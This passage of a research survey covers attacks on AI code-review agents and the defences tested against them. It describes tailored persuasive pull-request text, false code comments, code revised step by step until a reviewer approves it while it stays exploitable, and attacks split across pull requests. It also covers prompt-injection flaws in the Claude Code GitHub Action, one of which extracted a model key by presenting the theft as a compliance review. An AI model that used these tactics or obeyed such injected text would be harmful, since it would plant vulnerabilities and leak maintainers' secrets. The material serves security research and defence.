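The researchers then added stock claims that an expert had written the code, that the code was correct, or that the change did something safer than it did. They put these claims in the descriptions, commit messages and comments, and tried every combination on every vulnerability, for a total of 264 tests. The claims turned only one rejection into an approval. CodeRabbit gave that approval, but it rejected the same pull request in all five reruns.

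Some claims made the agents more suspicious. Claude Code wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". It also rejected the one change it had accepted earlier, after the description claimed that the change added a protection it actually removed.

### Rewording until the reviewer agrees

In the successful attack, a language model analyzed each change and the project's conventions, then wrote a tailored argument for merging it. On the first attempt, Claude Code approved 8 of the 17 changes and CodeRabbit approved 7 of the 16. When the agent rejected a change, the attacking model used the review to revise its argument, up to ten times.

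By the end, Claude Code had approved all 17 changes and CodeRabbit 15 of 16. These totals include the four that had passed without an attack, so the rewording overturned all 16 of Claude Code's original rejections and 12 of CodeRabbit's 13. Claude Code approved 13 of the changes within two revisions and the rest within four, while CodeRabbit sometimes needed many more. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average.

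One change removed an authorisation check from strapi, a content management system. The change's description included a supposed mathematical proof that it could not expose private data. The proof assumed that users could see only the records they were allowed to see, which the deleted check had ensured. Claude Code gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. In another project, the agent accepted the argument that a flawed protection is worse than none because it creates false confidence.

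The only change that never passed was in pgAdmin, a database administration tool. It restored code that runs text as a program, and CodeRabbit objected to the function responsible in every round, whatever the description said. The researchers attribute this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning. The attacker could not argue around a simple rule against one dangerous function, but such a rule cannot cover flaws that depend on context.

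The approvals were fairly stable. The researchers repeated the review of each approved change five times, and the agents approved it again in 76 per cent of the Claude Code reruns and 66 per cent of the CodeRabbit reruns. A project might catch some attacks by running several reviews and acting on any rejection. The researchers did not test this defence, and an attacker could also test a change against several reviews before submitting it.

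### Many private attempts against one review

The agents' verdicts vary, so some approvals could have been due to chance. To check this, the researchers resubmitted each originally rejected change ten times with the plain description. Claude Code approved 4 per cent of these resubmissions and CodeRabbit 8 per cent, so repetition alone had little effect.

They also generated ten new descriptions for each change that had needed revision, without showing the attacking model any review. At least one description worked for 4 of 9 changes with Claude Code and 3 of 8 with CodeRabbit, but none of the approved versions passed all five reruns.

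The first of these results shows that some vulnerabilities were easier to disguise than others. Claude Code approved 13 of the 90 new descriptions, or 14.4 per cent. If every description had independently had that chance of approval, ten attempts would have produced at least one success for about 79 per cent of the vulnerabilities (1 − (1 − 0.144)<sup>10</sup>). The actual share was 44 per cent. Some changes were evidently much harder to get approved, and for those the attacker needed the reviewer's explanations as well as more attempts.

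The attacker collects these explanations while testing pull requests on a private copy of the project, so the real project receives one polished pull request and has no record of the earlier failures.

In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model as the reviewer, which may have helped it find persuasive arguments. But CodeRabbit, which does not disclose its model, approved nearly as many of the changes.

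### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

Stock claims failed against Claude Code and CodeRabbit, but other reviewers are easier to persuade. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reversed 150 real security fixes and used language models to write 15 kinds of description for each, producing 2,250 pull requests. The code stayed the same across the 15 versions, which isolates the effect of the description. The review agents could search the repository and its files, and their instructions did not mention security.

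To focus on difficult cases, the researchers kept only the 1,062 pull requests that at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved. They then tested agents running on eight models, including those two. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70 per cent or more of the changes under every kind of description. The other agents often rejected fewer than 40 per cent when the descriptions were most persuasive. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had low rejection rates partly because every change in the set had already deceived at least one of them.

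The most important factor was whether the agent could check the claim. Some of the most effective descriptions said that the maintainers had already approved the change in an earlier discussion, or that a new version of a dependency required it. The agent often accepted these claims even though it had no access to the supposed discussion or the evidence about the dependency. GLM-5 approved some changes because of an alleged earlier approval, but rejected over 80 per cent of the same changes when they came with other descriptions.

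Agents were better at rejecting claims in the description that the diff contradicted, such as a claim that the pull request added tests when it did not, or that the program's behaviour was unchanged when it had changed.

Other descriptions said that a deleted security check was redundant because another part of the program did the same job. The agent could have searched the repository for the other check, but it often repeated the explanation and approved the change without looking. These failures seem easier to fix, because the evidence is available and the agent only has to be made to look for it.

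Grok Code Fast rejected only 10 per cent of the changes that came with an emotional plea to hurry, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80 per cent. Opus 4.7 recognised the manipulation most often, describing about a quarter of the pull requests as deceptive in some way.

These results are more consistent with those of Alexopoulos and colleagues than they first appear, because in both studies the stronger agents usually withstood a single attempt at persuasion. Melo and colleagues did not let the attacker revise a description after a rejection, so their figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

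### False comments in the code

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) restricts the attacker to code comments, which do not affect how a program runs. In its scenario, a malicious coding agent writes a new function that works but contains a null-pointer dereference. This means the program uses a memory address that may be empty, which usually makes it crash. The agent then claims in a comment that the problem cannot occur.

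The researchers built 125 such cases from real vulnerabilities and tested four research systems that look for flaws in code. When a system reported the flaw, the attacking model used the system's reasoning to identify the assumption its verdict depended on, then wrote a comment contradicting that assumption. It could revise each comment up to five times. An attack succeeded if a system that had correctly flagged the code then classified it as safe.

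The attack succeeded in 91.2 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the system. A fixed comment calling the pointer safe succeeded in only 2.6 to 17.3 per cent. Tailoring the comment to the system's reasoning therefore accounted for most of the attack's success, as tailoring did for the descriptions in the CodeRabbit and Claude Code tests. The method also worked in 73.1 to 100 per cent of cases on a second type of flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

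The most persuasive comments imitated a careful security analysis or a report from a checking tool. Fake test results were less effective, partly because the systems correctly reasoned that passing tests may not cover every situation. The attack fooled one system every time. In that system, several AI agents debate whether the code is vulnerable. One agent is assigned to defend the code, and the false comment gave it an argument that often persuaded the others.

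All four systems ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o, and the attacker had unlimited access to their reasoning. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested reviewers running Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 and found that these attacks through text and comments worked less often than revising the code itself.

### Taking the author's words away

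If the text accompanying a change deceives the reviewer, the project can remove that text before the review. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the changes their attack had gotten approved, removing the description first and then the commit message and code comments. The table shows how many of these changes the agents still failed to reject.

| What the reviewer received | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
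|---|---|---|
| Plain change, no attack | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Change with the refined attack | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Attack without the description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Attack without the description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Attack without the description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Attack without any of the three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Removing the description, commit message and comments restored both agents' original performance, so the only changes that still passed were those that had passed without an attack. Removing only the description helped much more with Claude Code than with CodeRabbit, where a misleading commit message or comment alone could be enough to get a change accepted.

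The researchers refined the text against agents that could read it, then removed it without letting the attacker adapt to the defence. Documentation, tests and function names can also contain misleading claims, and these remain in the change.

The reviewer also loses honest authors' explanations. Without them, it may be unable to tell whether a change that gives more people access to a page is an intended feature or a serious mistake. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rule out removing all comments, citing earlier research in which comments helped models detect vulnerabilities.

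Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how many attacks the agents detected without the text, but not how many honest changes they would wrongly reject. A project could reduce any such rejections by removing the text only for a separate security review and letting the ordinary review use the author's explanation.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four defences that leave at least some comments in place. The table shows how often their attack still succeeded against each of the four systems.

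| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Tell the system not to trust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Also tell it to judge the code before considering comments | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Add an earlier, separate analysis of the code without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Remove comments that the visible code cannot confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

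Warnings did little for three of the four systems. A system might write that it should not trust the comment, then use the comment's claim as fact a few sentences later. A separate analysis worked perfectly for VulnLLM-R but barely helped VulTrial, whose agents could argue that the first analysis was wrong.

The filter in the last row uses another language model to decide which comments the code supports. Its results look best, but its test was easier. The attacker could keep revising its comments against the other defences, whereas the researchers tested the filter on finished comments. An attacker who could revise comments against the filter might do better. The filter would also remove true comments about code it cannot see.

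Melo and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a reviewer that first lists the author's claims and then tests each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. It would still use the helpful part of the author's explanation, but would disregard a claim of earlier approval until somebody found the approval.

### Blocked for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments count a rejection as a success for the reviewer, but an agent can reject a dangerous change because of another problem and miss the vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted any rejection over a critical concern, so Claude Code and CodeRabbit may have missed the restored flaw in some of the changes they originally rejected.

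Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. For each malicious pull request, they specified in advance the vulnerability a correct review had to identify. They then compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard, their own reviewer, on 31 pull requests. PRGuard first proposes a specific vulnerability, then searches the repository for evidence of it. The rows in the table overlap because some of the newly discovered flaws were missing checks.

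| Pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| 14 that lacked a necessary security check | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 with newly discovered flaws in real projects | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In one of the real projects, a change let users resume an automated task by supplying its identifier. The program did not check whether the task belonged to the user's project, so a user could resume someone else's task and see its data. CodeRabbit blocked the change for a different reason, which was how the browser displayed secrets. A maintainer who fixed the display and merged the change would have left the serious flaw in place.

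Missing checks are hard to notice because there is no faulty line. The reviewer has to know that a check belongs there, often by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. In seven of the 31 cases, the evidence needed to spot the flaw was outside the files that the pull request changed, and CodeRabbit missed it in all of them.

The comparison probably favors PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard with GPT-5.5 discovered the 12 flaws in the last row. However, the figures in the table come from a separate run with a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek version also wrongly blocked 4 of 50 harmless changes. CodeRabbit reviewed only six of those 50, and neither tool blocked any of the six. The evidence that CodeRabbit often gave the wrong reason does not depend on PRGuard's score.

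Newer models also miss vulnerabilities when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including the Firefox browser. Eight leading models identified between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol finding the most. A flaw counted as identified only if the model explained its cause, and another language model judged the explanations.

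In 68 per cent of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. A test that checked only whether the agent had flagged the right file would have counted these as detections.

Tools designed for security reviews did not always help. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent had a rate 7.7 points higher on the changes it finished reviewing, but it cost more and produced more reports for a maintainer to read.

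## Revising vulnerable code until an AI reviewer approves it

When a reviewer blocks a dangerous change because of a lesser problem, the contributor can fix that problem and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still in it. Gong and colleagues measured how often this works in an October 2026 study. In their method, AFCRA (Adaptive Feedback-guided Code Revision Attack), the change's description stays neutral, and after each rejection an attacking agent fixes what the reviewer objected to while trying to keep the code exploitable.

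### Checking that the vulnerability survived

An attacker who rewrites the code, rather than only a description, may remove the flaw by accident, and a reviewer would then be right to approve the code. Gong and colleagues therefore counted an approval as a success only if they could still exploit the approved code.

Their benchmark, AFCRA-Bench, contains 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) from 132 repositories. The vulnerabilities cover 84 types of weakness and eight programming languages or platforms, though almost half are in Node.js packages. Each case includes the vulnerable code, the developers' fix and a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is an input or test that triggers the flaw. The researchers kept a case only if the PoV worked on the vulnerable code and failed on the fixed code.

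Each attack began with a pull request that restored the vulnerable code. The reviewer was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 or, in a second series, Codex running GPT-5.5. It could run the code and read earlier reviews of the same pull request. It was instructed to inspect every changed part and confirm that earlier problems were gone. The attacker got at most five reviews.

A separate evaluator agent tested each revision before the reviewer saw it and again after an approval. If a revision blocked the original PoV, the evaluator could adapt the PoV to the new code. The adapted version had to violate the same security requirement, and the developers' fix had to block it, so the attacker got no credit for an unrelated bug. A researcher also judged the 33 revisions that Sonnet 5 had wrongly approved and the 33 genuine fixes, without knowing which was which. Two cases were uncertain, and 61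 of the other 64 judgements agreed with the tests.

The attacking agent ran on Sonnet 5 because GPT-5.5 usually refused the role in preliminary tests. When the agent refused, the researchers started a new session, and the refusal did not use up a review. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can get a model to cooperate.

### A correct repair that left the files exposed

One case is SEND, a Node.js package that serves files from a chosen folder to a website's visitors. The restored code checked only whether the requested path began with the folder's name. A check like this for a folder called "files" also accepts a neighbouring folder called "files-private". The reviewer noticed this, rejected the change and asked for a check at the folder's boundary.

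The next revision contained that check. The reviewer ran the program and confirmed that it blocked requests for files outside the folder and still delivered legitimate files. The reviewer then approved the change.

All of these observations were correct, but the program could still deliver files from outside the folder. The new check examined only the text of the path. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere. If the folder contained a link to an outside file, the link's path passed the check and the operating system opened the outside file. The evaluator's PoV retrieved a file this way.

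The reviewer checked only whether its own objection still applied. To catch the flaw, it needed to check the underlying requirement that no visitor can get a file from outside the folder by any route.

The same thing happened with glob-parent, a package that processes file paths. The reviewer objected to a search pattern that could take extremely long to run on certain inputs, which would let an attacker stall the program. The revision replaced the pattern with code whose running time still grew with the square of the input's length. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone and approved the change without measuring how long the new code took.

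In these failures, a genuine repair misled the reviewer and the description made no false claim, so they don't fit neatly under hijacking or misleading framing.

### How often each attack worked

Gong and colleagues ran three earlier attacks on the same 159 cases, also with at most five reviews each. The table gives success rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Against Sonnet 5 | Against GPT-5.5 |
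|---|---|---|---|
| AFCRA | Code | 20.8% (15.2–27.7) | 15.7% (10.9–22.2) |
| Contextual-bias injection, from Alexopoulos and colleagues | Title and description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% (4.8–13.5) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |
| SEVRA, from Melo and colleagues | Description, in five separate attempts | 4.4% (2.1–8.8) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |
| ALIBI, from Wu and Nita-Rotaru | A code comment, revised after each rejection | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) | 1.3% (0.3–4.5) |

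AFCRA's lead over each of the others is statistically significant with both reviewers. Of its 33 successes against Sonnet 5, 23 (14 per cent of the 159 cases) needed at least one revision. The reviewer wrongly approved the other ten at the first review, before any revision.

Only six of the 33 vulnerabilities also got past Sonnet 5 in any of the three text and comment attacks. So at least four of the ten that passed at first review must have failed in all three, although the vulnerable code was the same. Either the persuasive text made the reviewer more suspicious, or its verdicts vary a lot between runs. The researchers ran each attack once per case, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

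Against Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded much more often when it could edit the pull request's text and reply to the reviewer as well as revise the code. With all three abilities, it succeeded in 70 of 159 cases, or 44.0 per cent (36.5–51.8). The rate was 25.8 per cent without replies and 22.6 per cent without text edits, neither significantly different from the rate for revising code alone. The researchers did not test these combinations against GPT-5.5.

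In a package called collection, the reviewer had found that the code failed to check for a special key name that can alter how other objects behave. The attacker guarded one of two routes and claimed that an existing function protected the other, but that function checked a different set of keys. The reviewer had noticed this gap when the attacker could change only the code. Given the attacker's explanation, it approved the change without tracing which keys each part checked.

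### Why persuasion worked so much less often than before

In their own study, Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 vulnerable changes approved with contextual-bias injection. The same type of attack succeeded only 8.2 and 1.3 per cent of the time here, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Original study | Test by Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models; CodeRabbit | Claude Code with Sonnet 5; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
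| Reviews per vulnerability | Up to 11 | Up to 5 |
| Running code | Not allowed for Claude Code | Allowed |
| Text the attacker could edit | Description, commit message and code comments | Title and description |
| Earlier rejections | Stayed on the attacker's private copy | Visible on the pull request |
| Success | Two researchers classed the review as an approval | The reviewer approved, and the code was still exploitable |

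The limit on reviews would have lowered CodeRabbit's total, but it cannot explain the change for Claude Code, which gave all its approvals in the original study within five reviews.

The stricter definition of success probably matters little too. Contextual-bias injection doesn't change what the code does, so an exploitable flaw stays exploitable. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not run exploits, and a few of their restored flaws may not have worked, but this could hardly explain a fall from 97 to 8 per cent.

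The narrower choice of text would have mattered more for CodeRabbit because it relied less on the description than Claude Code did. Nobody has tested whether a misleading description alone would have been enough for Claude Code.

The remaining explanations seem plausible but are untested. Newer models may be harder to persuade. The difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in the new test suggests that the model matters, although those reviewers also ran in different tools. The ability to run code may also have helped, because a reviewer that requests a forbidden file and receives it has direct evidence of the vulnerability, however the change is described. Separating these effects would require repeating one of the experiments with only the model changed, then with only code execution switched off.

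It may be just as important that the reviewer in the new test could read its own earlier objections next to the attacker's latest argument. An attacker who rehearsed on a private copy and then opened a fresh pull request might do better than 8.2 per cent. The new test also used different vulnerabilities and review instructions. In the original Claude Code tests, the instructions came from the projects themselves.

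The low figures therefore don't show that current reviewers resist persuasion in general. In the tests where the attacker could revise code, edit text and reply, Sonnet 5 accepted misleading explanations when they came with a partial repair.

The fall in ALIBI's success rate from over 90 per cent to 1.3 per cent has some clearer causes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attacked small or older models, and their attacker could try ten styles of comment and revise each up to five times, using as many as 60 queries per vulnerability. Even with the five best styles, the success rate on the most resistant systems was only somewhat above 50 per cent after about ten queries and reached roughly 90 per cent after about 30, so a limit of five reviews would have severely restricted the attack even against the original targets.

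SEVRA's low rate is less surprising because the strongest agents had already resisted it in tests by Melo and colleagues, and the reviewer here also had instructions to check security.

### What the reviewer's explanation gives away

A useful review states what is wrong and where, and an attacker can use the same information. Gong and colleagues repeated AFCRA against Sonnet 5 with less feedback:

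| What the attacker received | Successes out of 159 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 19 | 11.9% |
| Verdict and location of the problem | 25 | 15.7% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 33 | 20.8% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant. With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in the same 19 cases as with the verdict alone, and in 14 more.

The researchers recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding the location and explanation once a security problem appears. This would make it harder for honest contributors to fix their code. In *SWE-Review*, a 2026 study the researchers cite, coding agents revised 100 faulty patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents resolved the underlying issue in 8 per cent of cases when given only the verdict, and in 21 per cent when also given an explanation.

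Withholding feedback would also do little against an attacker who can run a private copy of the reviewer and read its full explanations. It makes more sense when the reviewer's configuration is secret, or when a maintainer receives the details and decides what to pass on.

### Reviewer strategies on the 33 successful attacks

Gong and colleagues then tested five changes to the reviewer on the 33 vulnerabilities that AFCRA had got past Sonnet 5. The attacker again had five reviews and full feedback. All the changes except switching to a stronger model used Sonnet 5. The costs cover the reviewer's work on all 33 cases.

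| Strategy | Attacks stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 of 33, by selection | $12 |
| Use a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 of 33 | $96 |
| Run static analysis and block unresolved findings | 20 of 33 | $50 |
| Recheck the whole diff in every round | 22 of 33 | $53 |
| Check whether the revision removes the root cause | 23 of 33 | $52 |
| Run a supplied exploit before approving | 29 of 33 | $73 |

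Root-cause checking addresses the weakness in the SEND review because the reviewer must check whether the harmful behaviour is gone, regardless of changes to the line it criticised. In jquery-validation, a package that checks web forms, this reviewer tested a revised search pattern on a difficult input, found that the pattern was still slow, and rejected the revision. But the reviewer can check the wrong behaviour. In msgpackr, which encodes data, it tested for unwanted changes to JavaScript objects, but the flaw was a function that could keep calling itself until the program crashed.

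Running a supplied exploit worked best, but the researchers treat this as an ideal case because a reviewer rarely has an exploit for an unreported flaw. A project could come close for its own past vulnerabilities by keeping a test for each one and running it on every pull request. This would still not be complete protection. In one of the four misses, the reviewer ran a substitute test for a different flaw. In another, the reviewer accepted protection limited to ordinary web addresses, although it had seen the same problem with other types of address.

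The strategies often caught different attacks. Each of the 33 attacks failed against at least one strategy, and the four strategies that don't need a supplied exploit together caught 30. Running all four would have cost about $250, or $7.60 per vulnerability, compared with $0.36 for an ordinary review.

These counts probably overstate how much the strategies helped. The researchers selected the 33 cases because an ordinary review had failed on them once, and they did not rerun that review for comparison. Their tests with additional permissions suggest what a rerun might have shown. With the same reviewer and an attacker that had at least as much freedom, 9, 13 and 16 of the same 33 attacks failed. If a rerun would have stopped a similar number, the 18 that Fable 5.1 stopped are not much of an improvement. The evidence for root-cause checking is somewhat better, and the result for the supplied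 exploit is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also did not test the strategies on the 126 cases where the ordinary review had stopped the attack, so a strategy might miss some attacks that an ordinary review catches.

A strict reviewer is of little use if it also rejects sound work. Gong and colleagues gave all six reviewers the developers' original fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, and all 198 reviews ended in approval. This is encouraging, but the reviews cover only 33 different changes. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound changes would still approve 33 in a row about 18 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>33</sup>). The changes were also finished security fixes, which a security-minded reviewer should approve more readily than new features or unfinished contributions.

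### Harm spread over several pull requests

In AFCRA, the whole vulnerability is in a single pull request. An attacker can also split it across several, so that none is dangerous until the project has merged them all. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) presents 208 such attacks on ten open-source projects, nearly all written in Python. Most of the attacks consist of two or three pull requests. The researchers ran an exploit to confirm that each attack worked when complete and failed if any part was missing.

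They presented every attack in four ways. The first put the whole attack into one pull request, and the second gave each part its own. The third separated the parts with 16 genuine pull requests from the project's history. The fourth put each part in a pull request with a genuine change, under a description that plausibly covered both. The table shows how often the reviewer reported the planted vulnerability in at least one of the pull requests that introduced it.

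| Model and review agent | One pull request | Split | Split, with 16 others between | Combined with genuine changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot code review | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot code review | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
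| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Splitting an attack into parts left detection level or raised it slightly, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to raise an alarm and one correct alarm was enough. Mixing the parts with genuine work lowered detection by 10 to 18 percentage points compared with a plain split. These mixed changes also used misleading framing, since the description gave an innocent reason for the whole change.

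One attack made two changes to a login feature that remembers trusted browsers. The first kept a browser trusted after the user changed the password, and the second made the trust last longer. Together they let a thief keep using a stolen cookie, the small file that identifies the browser. As with SEND, the reviewer described the code correctly but missed what it allowed. It took both changes for deliberate compromises between security and convenience and reported no problem.

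Wang and colleagues also tested whether reviewers need the project's history. They used Haiku 4.5 in all three agents and placed 16 genuine pull requests between the parts. Hiding the history lowered detection from 55 to 44 per cent for OpenCodeReview, from 65 to 61 for Claude Code and from 56 to 52 for Copilot. The history helped, but the reviewers could often detect a dangerous part without it.

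The number of pull requests reviewed at once had a much larger effect. With 24 genuine pull requests mixed in, the three agents detected 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16 to 22 per cent when they reviewed all of them together.

The attacker in these tests did not respond to reviews, and the study used smaller or older models than Gong and colleagues did. Each figure comes from a single run, and another language model judged the reports. These limits do not easily explain the gap between separate and joint review, which was wide and appeared in all three agents. A project that replaced the review of individual pull requests with one AI audit before each release would probably detect fewer attacks of this kind, even though the audit would cover every part.

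## Restricting what an agent can read and do: the Claude Code GitHub Action

Most of the reviewer strategies that Gong and colleagues tested still depend on a model recognising a bad change. Other defences limit the damage when the model fails. A project can control who starts the agent, what the agent can open and run, and where its output goes. Software enforces these limits even if a prompt injection misleads the model. The Claude Code GitHub Action has most of these controls, but researchers have found gaps in several of them.

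### A file reader outside the sandbox

In a laboratory test published in June 2026, Microsoft obtained the key to Anthropic's model from a workflow that Anthropic had already partly protected. When a project lets people without write access start the action, Claude's shell commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which the action removes secrets. But the separate Read tool, which Claude uses to open files, ran outside the sandbox. Microsoft used injected text to make Claude open a system file that contained the main process's settings, including the key.

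Two other defences also failed. Both relied on recognising something the attacker could disguise. Claude would probably have refused a plain request to reveal a credential, but the injected text presented the task as a compliance review. GitHub's secret scanner hides keys that match known patterns, but Claude wrote this one in a form the scanner did not recognise.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The Read tool can no longer open some sensitive system files. This change is narrower than moving the tool into the sandbox, and it would probably not protect secrets a project keeps in an ordinary file.

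Microsoft first had an advanced AI model probe the action from outside for an hour, without success. The researchers found the flaw after they gave the model the source code and directed its work. So a maintainer who tries a few attacks on a workflow and sees them fail has learned little about whether it has gaps of this kind.

### Which step each control interrupts

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no AI workflow should combine all three of these: processing outsiders' text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A review agent has to read outsiders' text and post its findings, so the project should not give it access to secrets.

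It cannot remove all of them, because the job needs a credential for the model, which is what Microsoft obtained. Anthropic's user guide, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, describes a partial remedy. The workflow can prove its identity to Anthropic at the start of each run, so the repository stores no long-lived key. A stolen credential should then be useful for less time.

| Control | Step of the attack it interrupts | Main cost |
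|---|---|---|
| Limit who can start the agent | Getting the agent to read the attacker's text | Strangers' contributions get no automatic review |
| Take instruction files from the accepted branch | Passing off the attacker's text as project guidance | Honest changes to the guidance apply only after the merge |
| Permit only a few tools | Running the attacker's command | The agent can't do tasks that need other tools |
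| Give read-only access | Changing code, labels or releases | A person or another job has to make the changes |
| Keep secrets out of the job | Finding something worth stealing | The agent can't use services that require those secrets |
| Restrict the network | Sending data to the attacker's server | Maintainers have to keep a list of permitted sites |
| Separate reading from writing | Turning a hijacked agent's output into a change | The project has to build and maintain a second step |

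### Who can start the agent

By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for users with write access, and the Claude Code action also rejects bots. Maintainers can add exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Security*, they must name each custom bot they allow to start Codex, whereas the Claude Code action also lets them allow all bots at once. Anthropic's *Security* warns against this because the action does not check an allowed bot's permissions. On a public project, a stranger could create a bot that opens issues and use it to start Claude.

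The security researcher RyotaK found that strangers could sometimes do this without any such exception. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the check accepted any account marked as a bot. RyotaK (2026) writes in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the flaw could have let an attacker compromise any repository that used the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. He adds that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes. The flaw was rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, and the fixes are in version 1.0.94 of the action and later.

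Even if the workflow correctly checks who triggered it, the text Claude reads may come from someone else. The Hacker News describes an attacker who can edit issues but cannot start Claude. The attacker waits until a trusted user's issue has started the workflow, then edits the issue before Claude reads it.

The action tries to prevent this kind of substitution by ignoring comments posted or edited after the run began. In August 2026, Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described a way around that rule in projects where maintainers start Claude by labeling an issue. The action took the latest use of the label as the start of the run, no matter who had applied it. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage labels but not push code, could add a comment, then remove and reapply the label, and the action would treat the comment as if the maintainer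 had seen it.

In Jha's test, a value from the late comment ended up in a file that Claude Code committed and pushed. When only the maintainer had applied the label, the action left the comment out. The test ran locally with a substitute for the real model, so it shows the fault in the action but doesn't measure how often Claude would use such a comment. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5. Jha, whose company sells security testing, knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August. An attacker must already have a role in the project to use this method.

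These limits are a serious drawback for public projects. Anthropic notes that its example review workflow covers only pull requests from branches in the project's own repository, because GitHub withholds the model's key from workflows triggered by forks. The default is therefore safe against strangers' pull requests largely because Claude never reviews them. A project that wants those reviews has to relax a default, and most of the successful attacks on this action depended on such a change or on a trusted person starting the run.

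### Instruction files from the trusted branch

A maintainer who asks Claude to review a stranger's pull request passes every check on who may start the agent. Until version 1.0.74, such a request was enough to run the stranger's program. Claude Code starts the outside tools listed in a configuration file, .mcp.json. The action took this file from the pull request and enabled everything in it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). The harness started the program, so an attacker did not need to deceive the model.

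According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*, the fixed version restores .mcp.json and the Claude settings folder from the pull request's base branch. Projects that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves. The GitInject attacks used another file, CLAUDE.md, so maintainers need to know whether their version protects every file that the agent treats as instructions.

Maintainers can also undo the protection through their own workflow. For workflows whose trigger exposes secrets to strangers' pull requests, Anthropic advises copying the accepted branch into the main folder and putting any proposed files Claude needs in a subfolder. Anthropic also publishes a simpler component, claude-code-base-action, which neither checks who started the run nor restores trusted configuration, so projects that build on it have to add both protections themselves.

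Reviewing a change under the old guidance barely inconveniences an honest contributor. But the control does not protect against a malicious instruction file that a project has already merged, as in Ghostcommit.

### Tools, permissions and secrets

In Anthropic's example review workflow, maintainers add only one tool by name, for commenting on lines of the pull request. If maintainers start Claude with a plain-text prompt, it has no shell or GitHub access until they grant some.

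A short list of allowed tools helps only if those tools are harmless, which is hard to judge from their names. Google's published workflow for Gemini CLI let the agent use five shell commands that print or search text. In the GitInject tests, Isbarov and colleagues got all three Gemini models to expose credentials by putting the request in a planted instruction file. A command that cannot change anything can still read a secret, as Claude's Read tool did in Microsoft's test. Removing shell access stopped every credential theft in the GitInject defence test, but it also blocked one ordinary task that needed the shell.

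Read-only permissions in the workflow file don't stop Claude from writing to GitHub, because by default the action logs in as the Claude GitHub App, which has its own write permissions. In Anthropic's example, the job has permission only to read code, issues and pull requests, yet Claude can post comments. Other Claude features share this app, so it also requests permissions the action doesn't use, such as changing workflow files. GitHub doesn't let a project accept only some of an app's permissions. A project that wants to grant fewer can create its own app with access to code, issues and pull requests, but must then maintain it.

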